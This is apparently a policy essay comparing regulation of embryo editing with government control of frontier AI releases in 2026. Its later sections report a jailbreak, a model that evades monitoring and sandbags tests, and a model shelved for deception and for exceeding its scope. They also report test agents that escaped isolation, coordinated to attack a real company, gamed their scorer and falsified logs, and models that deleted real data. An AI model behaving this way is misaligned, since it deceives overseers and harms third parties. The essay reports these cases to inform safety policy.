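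China's 2003 ethical guidelines forbade the genetic manipulation of human embryos long before CRISPR. Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022), in *Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"*, describe the sanctions as mild and the enforcement as lax. They treat the case as an example of the pacing problem, in which regulation lags behind technology, but the prohibition was early and lacked a serious penalty.

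### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and used CRISPR to try to disable a gene that helps the virus enter cells. The announcement appalled other scientists, and 122 in China signed a condemnation the same day. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection, and nobody could tell what else the editing might have done to the girls.

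Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui's team had forged an ethics approval. They also had little warning of the work. *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (Renzong Qiu, Ruipeng Lei and Xiaomei Zhai, *Issues in Science and Technology*) points out that He Jiankui claimed to have done many animal experiments but never published them. Publication would have shown his colleagues where the work was heading. Several American scientists knew about his plans, but none alerted the authorities in time. The world found out because a journalist discovered the trial's registration and He Jiankui wanted to publicise his results.

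China's old rules set no penalties, according to Qiu and colleagues, so prosecutors had to use a general law against practising medicine without a qualification. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* recounts that the court also convicted two colleagues and revealed that a third edited child had been born. In a January 2026 interview quoted by Zimmer (2026) in The New York Times, He Jiankui said all three children were healthy, but no independent doctor has confirmed this.

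China then amended its law in December 2020, so that anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to three years in serious cases and up to seven in the worst. The offence applies whether or not the person is a qualified doctor, and judges decide what counts as serious. It covers implanting an embryo rather than editing one, so it does not criminalise laboratory research.

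Other reforms apply earlier in the research process. China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 allows only approved organisations to carry out medium-risk and high-risk research, and provides for career bans of ten years to life. According to Wang and colleagues, health officials moved to replace a filing system for clinical gene editing with an approval system. The new Civil Code strengthened the rules on consent. These reforms still cannot stop a Chinese scientist from working in a country with weaker laws.

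### The companies that want to try again

In August 2025 an American company called Manhattan Project became the first to publicly announce plans to make gene-edited babies, NPR (2025) reported. Its co-founder, Cathy Tie, promised to work "in the light, with transparency". A Californian company, Bootstrap Bio, was already seeking money to edit embryos, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025).

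Neither company lasted long. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025, and Tie's company, by then named Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. They blamed internal conflict and a lack of money, according to a report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing.

Tie launched a replacement, Origin Genomics, the same month. It has promised to work only in the United States and to follow the law. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company was still testing its technology on cells in September 2026. Another company, Preventive, says it is investigating whether editing can be made safe enough to prevent genetic disease. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose prohibitions allowed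 exceptions. No company has announced a pregnancy.

The technology for editing human embryos has improved since 2018. In an experiment published in 2020, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR to cut a gene in human embryos, and about half failed to repair it properly. Some lost the whole chromosome. In June 2026 the laboratory reported that base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA instead of cutting both, had changed two genes without such extensive damage.

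Many of the new embryos were mosaics, with the change in some cells but not others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could pass an embryo whose other cells were faulty. The embryos also stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA rather than as a protein. Egli says the method is not ready for patients. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for IVF patients, is funding the next stage.

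Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because most can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would certainly pass on one of 19 genetic disorders. The larger market would be for taller or cleverer children. One biologist told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing was "only for enhancement", and suggested going abroad to implant the embryos within 12 to 24 months. Intelligence depends on many genes, and nobody knows how to raise it by editing embryos.

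Three cell and gene therapy societies think research on the risks of embryo editing will take much longer than a decade. One of them, the ISCT (2025), has called for a ten-year moratorium, and Smith and Hunt (2026) make the same case in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. The safety argument could be revised after such a delay, but their ethical objections would remain even if editing became safe.

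Fertility clinics are the best available place to enforce limits on heritable embryo editing. The editing materials are cheap and widely used, but someone has to collect the eggs and place the embryo in a woman's womb. The Broad Institute licenses base editing, and its written licences forbid heritable changes, but non-profit laboratories can do internal research without a written licence. American academics have observed what the biologist Alexis Komor calls a "gentleman's agreement" to limit embryo editing. Komor thinks the Columbia experiment may have broken it, and an informal agreement provides no way to punish violators.

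### A breach or a failed rule

It is more useful to judge a licence or ban by whether violations are rare, whether the authorities punish them, and whether other people copy them than by whether any violation occurs. People don't say that laws against burglary have failed whenever a burglary takes place.

| Violation | How common it was | Punishment | Copied by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm's satellites | One launch | $900,000 payment | No known launch by another American company after a refusal |
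| Exporting strong encryption | Widespread | Prosecutors dropped the best-known case | Yes |
| Volkswagen's test software | About 590,000 cars in the US | More than $20 billion; two prison sentences | Other carmakers settled similar accusations |
| Cruise's incomplete account | One crash | Suspended permits and fines | No known repeat |
| Mitochondrial donation in Mexico | One known birth | A warning letter | Yes, in Ukraine and Greece |
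| Gene-edited babies | Three children | Prison and fines | No confirmed case |

The encryption rule failed this test. Emissions certification also failed for diesel cars, despite the heavy punishment, because manufacturers could easily cheat the official emissions test. The European Union has since added on-road tests. The American restriction on mitochondrial donation kept the treatment out of American clinics but did little to stop it elsewhere.

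He Jiankui's experiment broke a rule that has otherwise held so far. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to follow him, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The key to ethical human germline editing is 'slow science'* (2019), but Russia's health ministry called the plan premature and no birth resulted. Punishment may have discouraged imitators, though the risk of harming a child and the lack of demand probably did too.

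The table can include only violations that someone discovered. He Jiankui publicized his experiment, but parents who had paid for a taller child would have good reason to say nothing, and a clinic abroad could keep its records private. The lack of confirmed cases since 2019 is therefore better evidence that editing is rare than that nobody has done it.

### When one violation could be catastrophic

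Some critics of bans argue that keeping violations "rare, punished and not copied" is too low a standard if one violation could kill millions of people. Punishment would not undo the deaths, and there might be no survivors for it to deter. These critics conclude that a rule is worthless unless everyone obeys it.

The standard is right, but the conclusion depends on how many people are able to break the rule. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories could make a deadly pathogen, and that without a rule each would have a one in 1,000 chance of releasing it in any year. The first release would come after about five weeks on average. A rule that cut each laboratory's chance tenfold would extend the average wait to a year. The delay would be worth having only if people used it to prepare vaccines or other defences.

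If only ten laboratories had the ability, the average wait under the same rule would rise from about 100 years to about 1,000, because there would be far fewer laboratories, each just as likely to comply. For catastrophic risks, governments therefore gain more by guarding a chokepoint and detecting preparations than by increasing the punishment. Without a chokepoint, even a widely obeyed ban may only delay a catastrophe.

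A partial rule could also make matters worse, by driving the work to countries with less careful laboratories or by persuading people that they no longer need defences. These are reasons to judge each rule by its effect on total risk, which can fall a long way without reaching zero.

Heritable editing does not fit the catastrophic case, because an edited gene spreads only through the children of people who carry it, over generations, and doctors could warn the families they could identify. He Jiankui's breach may have harmed three children, which is serious, but governments had time to strengthen the law before anyone repeated it.

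## Government control over the release of frontier models since 2023

Governments have tried most of the available ways to regulate AI since 2023. China requires approval before a chatbot is released to the public, the European Union bans some uses, and three American states require disclosure. No US federal statute requires approval for AI models, but in June 2026 the federal government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay the release of a third.

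| Measure | Instrument | Can the developer release a model if the authority says nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| US government testing, since 2024 | Voluntary testing | Yes |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | Yes |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Licence requirement, imposed after release | Not to foreign users |
| US request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Informal request | Yes, in law |
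| US accord with six companies, September 2026 | Voluntary pledge to hire auditors | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mandatory disclosure | Yes |
| China's rules for public generative AI services | Prior approval | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Disclosure, notification and safety duties | Yes |
| EU rules on prohibited practices | Outright ban on certain uses | Yes, but not for those uses |

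### From voluntary testing to the June order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on reporting test results within hours of returning to office in January 2025, but the government continued to test models by agreement with developers. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) notes that since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release. Many of the other leading developers joined in May 2026. The centre cannot stop a release, regardless of the test results.

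In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Banks and hospitals could use it to repair their systems, but attackers could also use it to break in. The White House responded with an executive order on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order instructs the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which systems are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

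An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final order doesn't specify what happens if the government is still testing on day 30. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could presumably release the model, though it might fear retaliation. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies can do the work. The cybersecurity agency that helps run the tests has lost a third of its staff under Trump.

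Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a review before public release. It also points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners before the public gets it. It adds that the president would have needed a statute to make the scheme compulsory. Ten days after signing the order, the administration turned to the export control statute.

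### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

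The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that a jailbreak could make Fable help with a cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

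Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less alarming jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company said that no safeguard can yet stop every jailbreak, so applying the directive's standard generally would halt almost all new releases.

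The government and Anthropic had already been in conflict for months. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label unconstitutional. The Commerce Department may have had a real security concern, but this history makes its motives hard to judge.

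### The legal theory

American export law allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company with a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law also covers some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department therefore seems to have reasoned that Fable was controlled technology, that letting a foreigner use it amounted to exporting it, and that Anthropic needed a licence to do so.

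Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in this theory. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself restricted nearly all foreigners and named no military-intelligence use. It also cited a broader provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but that provision still applies only to exports.

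The main question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends Fable a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

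The department could reply that access can give away the technology indirectly. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering a program from its object code, the form a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

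Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for blocking every foreigner from using the model for any purpose, unless Anthropic's filters were too poor to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Rozenshtein still considers the authority plausible, because the weights are clearly technology and some of Anthropic's foreign employees may have had access to them.

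On 23 June, a legal technology company sued the government over the order. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Fable was back by 1 July. The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Fable returned with stricter safeguards that pass users' requests to a weaker model more often, according to Londoño (2026) in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

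### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI released a preview to around 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

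OpenAI described the preview as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government and said it had acted at officials' request. Fortune (2026) notes that the company called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. On social media, Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

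### The secret framework and the accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The June order classified the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

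According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. It does not clearly define "state of the art". Excluding open models is odd from a safety point of view, since nobody can recall open weights, but it spares small open-source developers a review. Axios later reported that officials had shown companies the final text without letting them scan or photograph it, and that the text had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

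In September, 28 organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress, accept that some parts may need to stay secret but argue that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller ones at a disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders did not know about it.

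On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

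The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and no official has to approve their findings before a company releases a model.

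### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics from left and right say the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the order, the export controls, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret framework together give the president control over when companies may release a model and who gets it first. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to wait two weeks, and the article doubts that OpenAI was free to refuse. The article also warns that a president could secretly name one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other.

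Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the current arrangement may be worse. The FDA has to base its decisions on specific risks, give reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and outsiders still don't know what made Fable too dangerous or safe enough to return. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who has since joined OpenAI, similarly complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government power to block dangerous models but calls this version arbitrary and "post-hoc".

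The government disclaimed licensing in the June order, which is accurate about the order itself because it forbids nothing. Under the export controls, however, Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days before any foreigner could use two of its models. That is prior approval in the ordinary legal sense, although it began only after release. GPT-5.6 is a harder case because no law stopped OpenAI from launching it, but the company asked its customers to wait until officials agreed.

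The two releases show that the government can act as a licensing authority when it wants to, without the published standards, deadlines or appeals that normally go with a licence. But two releases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system. Several bills in Congress would create a formal process. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

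### Known costs and benefits

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost it without warning. Many security teams had been using the models to find and repair flaws. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the order hurt these defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A model's unexplained withdrawal may also make customers reluctant to rely on the next one. The delay to GPT-5.6 was shorter, and most customers had never used that model, so they could not have built anything on it. There is no public estimate of any of these losses.

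The main claimed benefit was time. An official told Axios, as quoted by Transformer, that Fable had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments could use the model.

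If officials used the 18 days to repair serious flaws in hospitals or power grids, the benefit could be large enough to justify the delay. But the government has not published how many flaws it fixed or whether its testers found anything new. Because the evidence that could settle the matter is secret, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* goes too far in arguing that the shutdown did not improve safety at all. The benefit was probably small if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, since attackers could still use GPT-5.5.

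### Disclosure laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places stricter duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models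 internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains that S.B. 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk and letting officials check those disclosures. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma about when to regulate, as long as the first serious accident is survivable. But like any disclosure law, it depends on officials having another power to act when a company truthfully reports something alarming.

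### Registration in China

China has the clearest example of prior approval for AI. Rules that took effect in March 2022 required certain internet platforms to register their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching a service. New rules extended this system to generative AI in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service before offering it to the Chinese public.

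China's official term for the process is closer to "filing" than "licensing". Loesel argues that it became a licence in practice because regulators withheld registration until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values". Loesel also opposes mandatory review in the United States and uses China as a warning to Washington, but the point about licensing is hard to dispute. The filing is a form of prior approval, as pesticide "registration" is in the United States.

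A 2024 technical standard describes what companies have to test and lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and no more than 4 per cent may be unacceptable. Companies also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

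Most of this concerns what a chatbot says. It would reveal little about whether a model could break into a computer network or evade its developer's control, the dangers that worried US officials in 2026.

Chinese companies have still launched many services under this system. The regulator had registered 302 by the end of 2024 and 346 by March 2025. The lists include only successful applicants, so they don't show how many companies failed or gave up. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the new rules took effect. Later applicants have often waited several months. A company that only uses a model internally, or offers it only to foreigners, does not need to register it under these rules.

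### Bans and duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. A company may not, for example, build a facial recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Governments and companies may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated situations. Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in serious cases such as a search for a kidnapped child. Police normally need a judge or an independent authority to approve each such use in advance, so this part of the ban contains a small licensing system.

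Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. They must document how a model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it.

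The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026, a year after they began. It can now demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Europe therefore has a statutory version of the power that Washington improvised against Fable, with written grounds for using it and a right to challenge the decision in court.

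Other parts of the Act are behind schedule. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the bans. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. The Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Parliament and member states backed a delay.

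### Which rules came first

The table applies the four-date test to three sets of rules and to Fable.

| | Chatbots for the Chinese public | General-purpose models in the EU | Frontier models in California | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 | By 2020 | By 2020 | April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos |
| Law | 2022, registration; August 2023, approval | August 2025 | January 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
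| First use | August 2023, after limited trials | By 2022, ChatGPT | By 2022, ChatGPT | 9 June 2026, public release |
| First recognised harm | By 2023, in other countries | By 2023 | By 2023 | None made public |

China's approval rule was in force when the first large chatbots opened to the general public there, though Chinese officials had by then seen ChatGPT spread abroad for nine months. The European and Californian rules came years after people first used general-purpose models, but they now apply before each new model is released. Similarly, drug law came after many medicines were already in use and was in place before thalidomide.

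The export controls on Fable came three days after its public release. The request about GPT-5.6 came before release but was not binding, so it does not count as a law in this test. Some of Europe's bans also came after the practices they prohibited had begun. The American company Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the internet for facial recognition years before the EU banned the practice.

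Washington issued the June order after a demonstration of what Mythos could do, before anyone had reported a disaster caused by the model. The September accord followed actual incidents. It calls for companies to make sure their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made this promise after disclosing that their own models had gone beyond their test environments.

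## Whether the precedents apply to frontier models

Supporters of licensing for AI often argue that approval has made medicines and aircraft safer, so it should do the same for frontier models. This argument depends on six premises. The table gives the closest precedent for each one and the main reason to doubt that frontier models fit it.

| Premise | Closest precedent | How frontier models differ |
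|---|---|---|
| Officials can define in advance what needs approval | Aircraft type certificates, with amendments for later changes | Nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists, and customers can change them |
| Tests before release predict harm after it | Drug trials | One model has countless uses and may behave differently under test |
| Harm begins at release | Gene-splicing research, where harm could begin in the laboratory | Models under test have already broken into outside systems |
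| Everyone must pass through a chokepoint | Reactor fuel, while a model is in training | Anyone can copy a finished model |
| An authority can keep up | Aircraft certification | Developers release new models every few months |
| Rivals abroad do not defeat the rule | Medicines for sales; nuclear diplomacy for development | A foreign model can do harm across borders |

An imperfect precedent can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also note that private organisations do much of the AI research, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the literature does not depend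 on the two technologies being closely alike. Some works borrow concepts such as deterrence, some treat failed policies as warnings, and others cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. Copying a law from one industry to another requires a closer match than these uses do.

### Defining what needs a licence

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so officials know what they have approved and can pool the experiences of everyone who takes it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI offers regulators such a clear unit to approve. No agreed measure of a model's risk exists, so laws mostly set thresholds based on the computing power used to train it. Critics say these thresholds include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Even *Certified Safe*, which supports licensing, lists the weakness of compute thresholds among the five main obstacles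 to licensing.

Officials could instead define the models that need approval by what they can do. OpenAI already uses both methods. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the compute thresholds set by law, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

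By September OpenAI had placed Astra in its critical category, which none of its earlier models had reached. It planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release because it could not show that the danger was absent. Prior approval puts the same burden of proof on developers.

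Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability threshold can determine whether a finished model needs approval for release, but not whether a company needs permission to start training. Regulators can use a computing-power threshold before training, although it is a cruder measure, because developers know in advance roughly how much computing power they will use.

Models also change after approval, because developers can train them further and customers can adapt them or connect them to other software. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model should count as a new one. Aviation handles a similar problem with amended type certificates, although Boeing's late changes to MCAS show that a regulator can miss an important modification. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, European rules require OpenAI to revise its safety report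 on a model if further training changes the model's abilities or new connections increase the risk.

Neither approach would work well for open weights, because thousands of people could modify them without telling anyone. A government could license the companies that adapt models, but Carpenter and Ezell note that these companies often lack the expertise and access needed to test a model thoroughly. The premise therefore holds fairly well for the few most powerful models while their developers control them, but poorly for modified copies.

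### Whether tests predict harm

Carpenter and Ezell consider the state of testing perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. A drug trial gives one drug to many similar patients and counts outcomes that doctors know how to recognise, whereas a general-purpose model might do very different tasks for different customers, such as writing a poem or running a payroll. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is, and with AI even the list may be incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

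Developers have made their tests more realistic. AI Brief (2026), a news summary, reports that OpenAI used about 1.3 million anonymised conversations to predict how its models would behave after launch. The predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. For example, if OpenAI predicted 10 bad answers in every 100,000, there would be about an even chance that the true figure was between 7 and 15. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks before it released GPT-6 Astra.

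Simulations of this size can measure common faults but not rare ones. If a model completed 54,000 tasks without a serious failure, statisticians could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails seriously in fewer than about one task in 18,000. A model within that limit could still have more than 5,000 serious failures a day if it handled 100 million tasks daily. The limit would also apply only to tasks like those in the simulation.

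A model may also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A regulator that relied on those tests alone could underestimate such a model's abilities.

The best evidence that tests can work comes from a model that OpenAI decided not to release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), but on 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the launch. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the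 original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions.

OpenAI gave up an important launch because its tests found a fault that it already knew to look for. Nobody can know how much harm the release would have done, just as nobody can count the deaths that a refused drug would have caused. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the results itself, so we can infer little from the case about what a company under more commercial pressure would do with a borderline result. Customers soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

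### Harm before release

Experimental drugs can hurt people before they go on sale, so the FDA controls trials as well as sales. AI models can also do harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

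OpenAI let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

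After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later found a fourth. Anthropic says that in each case the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. One model downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. Another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

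Government testers had an accident too. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

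A rule that applied only at release would not have covered these tests. The agents at OpenAI began using their main message board on 8 July, the day the Trump administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A version of GPT-5.6 took part in the attack alongside an unreleased model, so the government's control over the launch did not prevent it.

These accidents are a good reason to regulate how companies test. Someone who wants approval only at release could argue that testing caused them, so a law that required more tests would cause more. Testers do often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, but Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The NIH Guidelines of 1976 are the closest precedent for such rules, because they matched the containment of each gene-splicing experiment to its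 estimated danger, six years before the first product went on sale.

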